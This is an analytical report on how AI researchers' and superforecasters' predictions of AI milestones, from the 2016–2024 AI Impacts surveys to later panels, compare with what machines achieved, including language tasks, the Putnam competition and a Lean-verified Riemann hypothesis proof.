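| Translation learned from subtitles | 2026 | 2028 | +2 |
| Explaining game moves | 2026 | 2031 | +5 |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 | 2032 | +6 |
| Translation from a single parallel text | 2036 | 2032 | −4 |
| Best-selling novel | 2046 | 2032 | −14 |

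Ten of the thirteen dates moved later, although language models had improved greatly. The median forecast for the essay moved from 2023 to 2025, which was still three years away. Alexander's judges dated the achievement to 2023, so the median was about two years too late. Noise alone could shift the date for a single task with a few dozen answers by two years, but it would not move ten of thirteen dates in the same direction. Only the novel and the unknown language, the tasks that had looked most remote in 2016, moved substantially closer.

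The judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones. Four were language tasks: answering factoid questions, answering open-ended questions, answering questions without definite answers, and explaining the moves of a game-playing program. The fifth was learning to sort long lists of numbers. Three months before ChatGPT's release, the 2022 respondents had predicted that these tasks were four to ten years away, with questions without definite answers taking the longest. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT within a year of the survey, all five tasks already counted as "feasible" when the respondents answered, and the correct forecast was zero years.

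This comparison depends on whether ChatGPT met the standards. For factoid questions, a machine had to do better than an expert with access to the internet, but the first ChatGPT could not search the web and often stated falsehoods. A strict reader of that standard could defend a forecast of 2026 or 2027. For questions without definite answers, the standard was only "good answers", so the ten-year forecast is much harder to defend.

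Alexander counts nine milestones as achieved by June 2023, and says that eight of them fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence interval because they came before the date to which respondents gave a 10% chance. (The range from the 10% date to the 90% date is actually an 80% interval.) The eight should be compared with all 32 milestones the respondents forecast, rather than the nine achieved, because in the first year after a survey only events that come early can show a forecast to be wrong. If the respondents were well calibrated, about one in ten of the 32 milestones, or three, would eventually arrive before their 10% dates. Eight is clearly too many, though the excess is less extreme than Alexander's figures make it seem.

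Three of the nine milestones had already been met when the survey began. Pluribus, a poker program, had beaten leading professionals in 2019. All three judges agreed that this met the milestone of winning the World Series of Poker, but the median respondent expected that milestone to be met in 2027. The judges dated the milestones for writing simple Python programs and grouping unfamiliar objects to 2021, while the respondents expected both in 2025. AI Impacts had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match.

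Asking when machines would do things they had already done may have misled respondents. Someone who knew that the program Pluribus had won at poker might assume the organisers meant something harder and name a later year. Alexander considers this objection and replies that respondents could have answered "zero years", as a few did. He also uses the five ChatGPT tasks as a control group. Nobody had publicly achieved those, so the questions about them could not have misled respondents in this way, but respondents still put them about as far away as other hard tasks.

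The control group partly answers the objection by showing that respondents gave dates that were too late even where nothing in the question was strange. It can't show that they were unaware of Pluribus, since a puzzled expert and an uninformed one would both have written 2027. The confusion could also have spread, because each respondent saw several milestones, and someone who saw one that had already been achieved may have assumed that the organisers applied unusually strict standards to all of them. It is safest to exclude the three milestones that had already been achieved. Of the remaining 29, at least five were reached before their 10% dates within a year, when a calibrated group should expect about three over the whole period. This still suggests that the dates were too late, but the evidence is only moderate because one product accounted for most of the early arrivals.

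Alexander's preferred explanation is that people tend to predict the same wait whatever the year, so a task forecast to be seven years away in 2016 was still forecast to be several years away in 2022. The 2022 respondents had more evidence than those of 2016, but their dates for most language tasks were less accurate. Prominent researchers later said they had been surprised. Planned Obsolescence quotes Bengio telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he "and many others" had not expected such a leap, and Hofstadter recalling that he used to think anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Hofstadter remembers expecting a longer wait than the one Tegmark describes, although a human mind is also more than a fluent program.

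### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, when most respondents would have had a chance to use ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions stayed almost the same. According to *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*, 2,778 people took part, drawn from six leading AI venues instead of two.

The 2023 survey also included harder programming tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that its combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that within five years, by 2028, an AI system could build a website that processes payments, and that one could fine-tune a large language model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). In 2016, the combined forecast had been eight years for a program that could write a short sorting routine.

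AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the survey's design in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses.

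The table gives the dates at which the combined forecasts in the four surveys reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | All occupations automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

From 2016 to 2022, a period that included the transformer, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only two years, and their date for full automation moved 26 years later. Then, in about fourteen months, the HLMI date moved twelve years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' minds in a way that earlier models had not.

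The wider choice of venues could explain some of the change in 2023, because authors at a general AI conference may differ from those at NeurIPS. It is less likely to explain the further five-year shift in 2024, when the organisers again used six venues. The question's framing still had a large effect on the HLMI date, but each survey used both framings, so this effect should largely cancel out when comparing the combined dates from different years.

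The 2024 sample probably gives later dates than the whole field would. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Heads of those companies expect much faster progress than academic experts do, and their staff may agree with them. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, so researchers gave them before seeing any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

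### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, usually on politics and economics. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues brought them together with specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The two groups made forecasts about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, tried to persuade each other, and then forecast again. Most participants made their first forecasts around July 2022 and their final ones around October, just before ChatGPT was released. The AI questions included what the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks would be in 2024 and 2030.

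In August 2023, Steinhardt tried to judge the forecasts for 2024 before the results were known. He used the newest Metaculus forecast in place of the actual results, because Metaculus forecasters had another year of evidence and had done well the year before. Their median forecast for 2024 was 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Steinhardt then checked how much probability the Metaculus forecast gave to scores above each group's 95th percentile.

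| Chance, according to Metaculus, of a 2024 score above the group's 95th percentile | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 15% | 25% |
| MMLU | 30% | 50% |

If Metaculus was right, the superforecasters had given a 5% chance to an outcome that was about 50% likely. The specialists were also too confident, but less so. Their median forecast for MATH was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% that Steinhardt had forecast for 2024 at about that time. His distribution had a longer upper tail, with a 95th percentile of 97.5%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance to a higher score. Steinhardt attributes the longer tail to practice, because beginners tend to underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

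The superforecasters' initial forecast for MATH in 2024 was worse, with a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the 50% that Minerva had reached by the time many of them answered. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva paper, possibly for lack of time, and that the specialists may have done better because they had heard of it. In that case, the specialists' advantage would lie more in keeping up with new results than in judging the future, though it would be just as useful to someone who has to make a forecast soon.

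On this evidence, Steinhardt ranks Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last. He is judging his own forecasts, and part of the ranking compares forecasts with each other instead of with results. Even so, the order contradicts his guess the year before that experts would do worse than professional forecasters. He suggests that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who do not, and that people think harder about a forecast that will be scored than about a casual remark. If he is right about the second reason, Tegmark's colleagues may have given him later dates in conversation, or at least more careless ones, than they would have written in a survey.

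Both groups in the tournament underestimated how much training runs would cost. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, while Cotra, who writes the blog with Kelsey Piper, expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter who read the tournament's report found that the AI experts started with a much higher forecast than the superforecasters but lowered it after the discussions, which in the commenter's view made it much worse. People who expect low spending on training will tend to expect less capable models as well.

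The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to question the same experts repeatedly, and published its first results in 2025. In one question the panel considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

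Taken literally, this implies that the average expert saw at least a 23% chance of prize-worthy novels by 2030. But a reader of the announcement argues that it seriously misreports the answers to this question and misstates what the percentages mean. Until that dispute is settled, the figures are poor evidence of when the experts expect any particular ability.

The LEAP experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the general public's median forecast was 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, and the median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the most confident quarter of the panel gave AI at least an 81% chance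 of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The least confident quarter gave it at most a 30% chance.

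## How the 2016 forecasts have scored

Two people graded the 2016 forecasts in the first half of 2023, and both thought the researchers had done well. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that machines had met 10 of the 32 milestones. The respondents had expected them to meet about 9 by then. In June, Scott Alexander reported in *Asterisk* that six of the respondents' 50% dates had been too early and six too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He found only one clear failure. Respondents had been 90% sure that a machine would beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2022, and none had.

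Both verdicts cover all 32 milestones, but the timing of the language tasks differed from the rest. In Alexander's table, five of the six milestones that arrived well ahead of their dates are language tasks: transcription, Python code, open-ended questions, questions without definite answers, and explaining game moves. The sixth is re-creating a filmed scene from a new angle. Of the five milestones that were clearly overdue, only phone banking involves language. The others are StarCraft, Angry Birds, playing half of the Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and folding laundry. The forecasts balanced out largely because they were too late for language and too early for games and robots.

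### How Levermore kept score

Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, because the earliest date in the other framing was still three years away. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he treated anything a public system could do by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier. He then compared his verdicts with the chances respondents had given for feasibility within 5.5 years, one year less than the 6.5 he counted since the survey.

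Respondents in this framing had given dates for fixed probabilities, so Levermore had to estimate their probability for 5.5 years. He used the highest probability whose date had already passed, or 10% if none had. For the school essay the dates were 2, 7 and 15 years, so he counted the forecast as 10%. A straight line between the 10% date (2 years) and the 50% date (7 years) gives 38%.

Under this rule, a milestone counted at 10% adds 0.81 to the total if machines have met it and 0.01 if they haven't. A milestone counted at 50% adds 0.25 either way. Dividing the total by 32 gives the Brier score.

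Levermore's first version gave a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed two verdicts, marking StarCraft as unmet and explaining game moves as met, and the score rose to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect because he had counted that forecast at 50%, so the whole increase came from the verdict on explaining game moves. Changing the verdict on any other milestone counted at 10% would also move the score by 0.025. Levermore's 90% confidence range for the number of milestones actually met was 7 to 15, so the second decimal place means little.

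He suspected that rounding down had been unfair to the respondents. The table compares his rounded figures with the chances at 5.5 years given by linear interpolation. For milestones that had not reached their 10% date, the line starts from zero in 2016. The interpolated figures were calculated from his table for this report, and he did not publish them.

| Counted by Levermore as | Milestones | Average chance by straight lines | Met by February 2023 |
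|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 17% | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 59% | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 1 |

Rounding therefore accounts for about half of the apparent excess in the 10% group. But it also made the respondents' forecasts look more accurate on the seven milestones counted at 50%, because they had thought most of these more likely than that and most had not happened. With interpolation, the overall score is 0.22, almost the same as with his rule.

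### Would earlier or later dates have done better?

To see whether the respondents had been too cautious or too bold, Levermore moved all their dates later or earlier by the same factor and scored them again. Every shift made the score worse. However, applying his stated rule to his own table gives smaller penalties than he reports:

| All dates | Score reported by Levermore | Score by his stated rule |
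|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| As forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times closer | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Counting a milestone that has not reached its 10% date as 0% instead of 10% reproduces the higher scores he reports for the later dates. The original dates score best with either set of figures. But by the stated rule, moving all the dates by a factor of 1.2 worsens the score by only about 0.02, which is less than the effect of a single disputed verdict, so the test can't rule out that the dates as a whole were a fifth too early or too late.

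Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, so that the dates predicted for laundry, for example, might be assigned to essay writing. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled only once, and his result was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27. About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Giving each of the 32 milestones the same 29% chance, the respondents' average, would have scored 0.22.

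### The language tasks on their own

Levermore said that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics, but he did not score these areas separately. The next table uses his verdicts to score each area, and the calculations are again this report's own.

| | Thirteen language tasks | Other nineteen | All 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
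| Number expected after 5.5 years | 3.0 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Number judged met | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Brier score by Levermore's rule | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Brier score with interpolation | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

On the 13 language tasks, the respondents' average score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. Machines had achieved six of the tasks: transcription, Python code, explaining game moves and the three kinds of question answering. Under Levermore's rule, the forecasts for five of these counted as a 10% chance, and the forecast for factoid questions counted as 50%. Those five tasks contributed 4.05 of the 4.37 points in total, before averaging.

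Rounding inflates this score by less than 0.02. Interpolation raises the chances for the six tasks that machines had met, which improves the score. But it also raises them for the essay, translation and phone banking, which Levermore marked as unmet, and this cancels most of the improvement.

If the interpolated chances had been right and the tasks independent, the chance of six or more successes would have been about 4%. But the tasks were not independent. ChatGPT alone accounts for four of the six successes in Alexander's table, so the result is less surprising than that figure suggests. Choosing language as the category also biases the comparison. People single it out today because machines turned out to be good at it, and any group of tasks chosen for its successes will make past forecasts look too cautious.

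The respondents expected machines to achieve three of the thirteen language tasks within 5.5 years, and machines achieved six. According to the dates in Alexander's table, none of the six was achieved before the date by which respondents gave it a 10% chance. The respondents had thought early success unlikely for most of these tasks, but they had not ruled it out.

### Disputed verdicts

The best-known disagreement is over the school essay. Levermore marked it as unmet in March 2023, while Alexander dated it to 2023, the respondents' median year. Levermore had looked for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks and found none. One teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Another gave its answer to the survey's own question about whaling 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a British pupil of 14 to 16 but not a high grade. She praised the structure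 and grammar but wanted deeper analysis and specific historical detail.

These objections concern the first ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after Levermore published his grading, and he later said he thought GPT-4 met the standard. The two graders therefore disagreed mainly about the cut-off date. Counting the essay task as met would raise the score for the language tasks from 0.34 to 0.40, because his rule had assigned it a probability of 10%.

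Whether the Python milestone counts as met depends on one sentence in the survey, which says the machine is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Code-writing models are trained on vast amounts of public code, including many copies of quicksort, and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought that this disqualified them. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the user supplies with the request, not to the model's training data. His reading is more natural, since the StarCraft milestone also describes a machine "given a video of the screen", and that clearly doesn't rule out practice beforehand. But the respondents may have had in mind the harder task of working out quicksort for itself. If we count Python as unmet, the language score falls to 0.27.

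The sorting milestone raises a similar question. It required a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any in its training, without being told the form of the solution. Levermore cited a sorting method with a learned component that sorted up to a billion numbers faster than standard programs, but people had designed that method, so it is doubtful that the machine found the solution itself. Alexander credited ChatGPT instead. Their agreement that machines had met the milestone is therefore weaker than it looks. This doesn't affect the score, because Levermore's rule counted the milestone at 50%, which scores the same whether or not machines had met it.

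For ordinary translation, both graders recorded "not met", based on little evidence. Three bilingual acquaintances told Levermore they could still translate web pages better than the machine. Others who tried it at the time thought it was already good enough, except with idioms. No one in this exchange had run a proper comparison across the range of languages the survey question covered.

Both graders marked the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as unmet, but Zhang and colleagues had judged that DeepMind met it in 2020. If it is counted as met then, the score for the nineteen milestones outside language worsens from 0.13 to 0.17, which is still far better than the score for language.

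### What "feasible" implies about GPT-4

Alexander compared the respondents' dates with the years in which someone publicly showed a machine doing each task, but the respondents had forecast when the tasks would be feasible, which comes earlier. For the essay task, the forecast exactly matches the year of the public demonstration but slightly misses the date of feasibility. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so in March 2022 it was less than a year from having the model, and the task was already feasible by the survey's definition. GPT-4 existed for some months before its release, and at least one outside forecaster knew its exam results in 2022, so the task may have been feasible well before March 2022.

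The median date of 2023 in the fixed-probabilities framing was therefore at least a year late, but still a good forecast. The other framing did much worse, with a 50% date of 2036.

Levermore allowed a year for this, but he counted only what laboratories had made public. He noted that they might have met more milestones in private, which would make his count of ten too low. If he had treated GPT-4 as part of the state of the art in February 2023, he would have had to add the essay milestone and perhaps the translation one. Adding both would raise the language score to 0.46. Giving more weight to unreleased capabilities makes the 2016 language forecasts look slower relative to actual progress.

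### The ten-year forecasts

The fixed-years group estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The medians that AI Impacts published for the thirteen language tasks add up to 5.01, so the typical answers imply that about five would be feasible by then. The fixed-probabilities group's answers, interpolated to ten years, imply about seven.

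The table below gives two counts of the tasks machines have achieved. The strict count includes a task only if machines meet a demanding reading of the survey's wording, while the lenient count accepts a reasonable reading and decides doubtful cases in the machine's favour. Both counts rely on judgement, and another grader would decide some tasks differently.

| Task | Median chance by 2026 | Strict | Lenient |
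|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 65% | met | met |
| Factoid questions | 50% | met | met |
| Open-ended questions | 50% | met | met |
| Ordinary translation | 50% | not met | met |
| Reading aloud | 50% | not met | met |
| Python code | 50% | not met | met |
| Questions without definite answers | 40% | met | met |
| Phone banking | 40% | not met | met |
| Explaining game moves | 30% | not met | met |
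| Translation learned from subtitles | 30% | not met | not met |
| School essay | 25% | met | met |
| Translation from a single parallel text | 20% | not met | not met |
| Best-selling novel | 1% | not met | not met |
| Total | 5.0 expected | 5 | 10 |

Both graders already had four of the five strict successes on their lists in 2023. The survey's transcription milestone required only the level of a typical person, and OpenAI's Whisper program had come close to professional transcribers by late 2022. The main objection to the verdicts on factoid and open-ended questions was that the first ChatGPT could not look anything up. Chat programs can now search the web, which is the method the survey specified for finding answers.

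The fifth is the high-school history essay. In 2023, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers written by GPT-4 to their own undergraduate psychology exams. Markers failed to flag 94% of the answers, and on average the answers earned higher grades than those of real students. The exams were in psychology rather than history, but they were above high-school level. Someone scoring the forecast could still object that schools now use software that looks for machine writing as well as copying, although the 2016 respondents are very unlikely to have meant that kind of software.

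For most of the tasks on which the two counts differ, the result depends on a phrase in the question. Reading aloud had to fool "an expert listener". Psychologists at Queen Mary University of London found in 2025 that people took cloned voices for real ones nearly as often as they recognised real voices, but the listeners were members of the public and the clips were short. Ordinary translation only had to match an untrained bilingual, which current systems probably do in the large European languages. To meet the strict count, they would have to do so for most popular languages and most types of text.

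To meet the milestone on explaining game moves, a machine had to be able to explain its moves in any game it plays well. Levermore changed his verdict after ChatGPT explained its own moves in Scrabble, but that is only one game. A language model can also fluently explain a chess program's move in a way that has nothing to do with how the program chose it. The survey asked only for an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a lenient grader can overlook that mismatch.

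The phone-banking forecast is the hardest to score. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. The reversal is evidence against the product one bank was using, but weaker evidence about what a leading laboratory could build in a year if it tried, which was the survey's question.

Neither count includes the two unusual translation tasks or the novel. Google came closest to translation from a single parallel text in 2024, when it gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 sentence pairs in Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But a grammar book helps much more than one parallel document, and the survey's standard was a team of experts. Testing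 translation learned from subtitles would require training a system on films alone in the new language, which laboratories have little reason to do when other data exist. The novel's milestone may never be tested fairly, because reaching the best-seller list depends on fame and marketing as well as quality.

On the strict count, the fixed-years group was almost exactly right about the total, and the fixed-probabilities group was somewhat too optimistic. On the lenient count, twice as many tasks were feasible as the fixed-years group had implied. The Brier scores follow the same pattern:

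| | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years medians | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Fixed-probabilities medians, interpolated | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Which group forecast better therefore depends on how strict the grading is. The essay is the fixed-years group's worst result either way, because the median respondent gave it only a 25% chance. The counts could still change, because a system that first appears in early 2027 would have been less than a year away in mid-2026, and so feasible by the deadline.

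### Two larger misses in mathematics

The forecasts that look worst in 2026 concern mathematics. Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when a machine would match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, and when machines would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the Putnam result by about 2050 and of the theorems by about 2059. When asked for probabilities by fixed years, the median respondent gave each a 5% chance by 2026.

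AI systems reached the Putnam milestone in about nine and a half years. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all twelve problems from the 2025 contest, a result no human entrant can beat, and that a third solved eleven. *LEAP* (2026), a paper about a theorem-proving system unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, reports another perfect result.

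These systems write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a wrong proof is very unlikely to pass. They have advantages over students because they work from problem statements in a formal language and take more time. *LEAP* reports total running times of 822 minutes for its own system, 2,682 for Axiom's and 3,889 for Numina's, while students get six hours. The survey set no time limit.

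Success also did not require a system built only for mathematics. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, proved ten of the twelve problems when it could use Rocq, another proof-checking program. Its training data ended in May 2025, before the contest. The surrounding tools matter a great deal, though. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 ranking on 672 past Putnam problems, in which the best specialised system had solved 668, at an average cost of $68, and the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a single attempt at each, had solved 3.

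In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent gave the Putnam milestone a 10% chance of being reached within 15 years, by 2031. Machines reached it more than five years before that date. None of the language tasks that the graders credited in 2023 arrived before its 10% date, so by this measure the Putnam forecast was further off than the forecasts for those tasks.

The theorem milestone is harder to judge, and the evidence changed within months. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by mid-August with formally verified proofs. In January she had given about a 20% chance that an AI system could write a paper fit for a top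 journal or conference from scratch by year's end. She now considered that forecast "beaten in spirit", but several people told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided.

Then the pace increased. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of them came from a simple prompt to a model. They included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Experts have since analyzed this work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had developed with Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities'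 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement.

The survey's wording has four parts, and they don't all come out the same way:

- *Publishable in top journals.* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would clear this bar on importance alone. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a remark by the Oxford mathematician James Maynard that no human yet fully understands it, and journals normally publish arguments that people can follow.
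- *Routinely.* Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September.
- *Autonomously.* OpenAI's October results largely qualify. The Riemann proof does not, because Alpöge's expertise guided many rounds of work with Claude.
- *Generating the theorems to prove.* The best-known successes settled questions that mathematicians had already posed, so they are poor evidence for this part.

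Whether machines have met this milestone depends mainly on how strictly its last part is graded. If they have, they did so more than thirty years before the aggregate 50% date. But the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing gave the milestone a 10% chance of being met within ten years, by 2026. The forecast would therefore be a less extreme miss than the one for the Putnam, although its 50% date was further away.

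### Why nobody can score HLMI yet

The 2016 aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. It has not arrived. In August 2026, Cotra thought AI agents were still clearly unable to organise a wedding for 100 guests on their own. High-level machine intelligence would also require machines to do physical work, such as cooking the dinner, more cheaply than human workers.

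We can learn very little about who forecast well from the absence of HLMI by 2026, because nearly everyone expected it not to arrive by then. A respondent who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001, one who gave it 10% scores 0.01, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09. Their scores are close even though their forecasts were very different. The next stated date is 2036, for which the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 10% chance. That answer will score 0.81 if HLMI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't, but a single event would still be limited evidence of who forecast well.

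Levermore suggested that the good overall score should make people trust the respondents' longer-term forecasts slightly more, though he had found no evidence on whether accuracy over a few years carries over to decades. The split between language and the other tasks weakens his suggestion. The overall score can be good even if machines master language earlier than predicted and laundry later, but high-level machine intelligence requires every task, so its date depends on the last one they master.

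## Why forecasts and events came apart

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave dates that were too late for language and too early for several games and for folding laundry. General caution or enthusiasm would have shifted all the dates in the same direction, so errors in both directions are hard to explain by a single attitude. Writers on the surveys have proposed several causes, and more than one may have contributed.

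### Opinions formed on the spot

Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents had no opinion on these dates until someone asked for one. In Asterisk he compares them to people in a 2010 poll, which found more support for letting "gays" serve in the military than for letting "homosexuals" serve. He thinks people knew that the two words meant the same thing, but those without a firm view made one up as they answered and were swayed by the friendlier word. Likewise, someone who had spent years on computer vision might never have wondered when a machine would write a good history essay.

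If so, unimportant changes to a question should change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues found that framing affected the answers to every forecasting question they asked. AI Impacts had seen much the same effect when it tried the questions on paid online workers, so expertise evidently did little to reduce it.

Respondents' reports about themselves are less clear-cut. A third said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, while 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal. But the question was about HLMI, and someone who had thought hard about it may never have thought about phone banking. Thinking about a question for a long time also does little to improve forecasts if the forecaster never learns how earlier ones turned out.

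Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is the usual evidence on this point. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than guessing, while those who drew on many sources and admitted doubt did better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had performed, though specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields.

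Gardner and Tetlock contrast these experts with weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, soon learn whether they were right, and are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists the conditions under which experts tend to judge well, including repeated tasks, quick feedback and problems that can be split into parts. Forecasting a date for human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions, but forecasting one for transcription meets more of them, because researchers publish error rates every year and can watch them fall. This fits the 2016 answers, in which the largest inconsistency, 77 years, was between the two questions about machines matching people at everything.

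Forecasts can beat guessing even 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the 25-year scores as 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so guessing earns 0.5. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Someone who knew in 1997 which countries had reactors and dangerous neighbours already knew much of what would matter in 2022. The transformer did not yet exist in 2016, so a machine-learning researcher that year could not have known about it.

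Tetlock and colleagues also describe a bias that might explain why people answer differently when asked how likely an event is within a fixed number of years than when asked when it will reach a fixed probability. Someone who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year should see a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But many people judge how dangerous the world is and give nearly the same probability for any period. If the 2016 respondents had done this, the probabilities they gave would have risen too little between 10 years and 20.

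Judging by the published medians, respondents took the length of the period into account. For the school essay, the median respondent gave a 25% chance within 10 years. If the chance per decade stayed constant, that would imply 1 − 0.75² = 44% within 20 years, and the median answer was 50%. The medians rose faster than a constant rate would imply for ten of the thirteen language tasks. However, a constant rate is a low standard for a field that was improving quickly.

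If people made up their answers on the spot, as Alexander suggests, their errors should be random. Averaging a few dozen answers would cancel much of the error, and what remained would make the forecasts too early for some language tasks and too late for others. But five of the six tasks that arrived well ahead of their forecast dates were language tasks. Unsettled opinions can explain why the forecasts changed so much with the wording, but something else must have made the language forecasts too late.

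### A customary number of years

People may also pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and keep giving it as time passes. Alexander cites Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Thirty years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Alexander suggests that for smaller tasks, people may say "about six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not impossible, whether they are forecasting in 2016 or 2022.

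If respondents had simply predicted the same number of years away each time, all the dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between that and no change. The mean shift was about one year, because the forecasts for writing a novel and for two mathematical tasks moved much earlier. For the thirteen language tasks, the median shift was two years.

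The medians for individual milestones don't quite fit a fixed wait. In the fixed-probabilities framing, 15 of the 32 milestones had a median of exactly ten years in 2016, and 16 of the 32 had a median of exactly five in 2022. Eight tasks, including transcription and open-ended questions, went from ten years to five, so their predicted dates moved by only one year. Respondents seem to have picked from a short list of round numbers, which is a crude way to forecast, but they were still responding to something, since they more often picked a smaller number in 2022.

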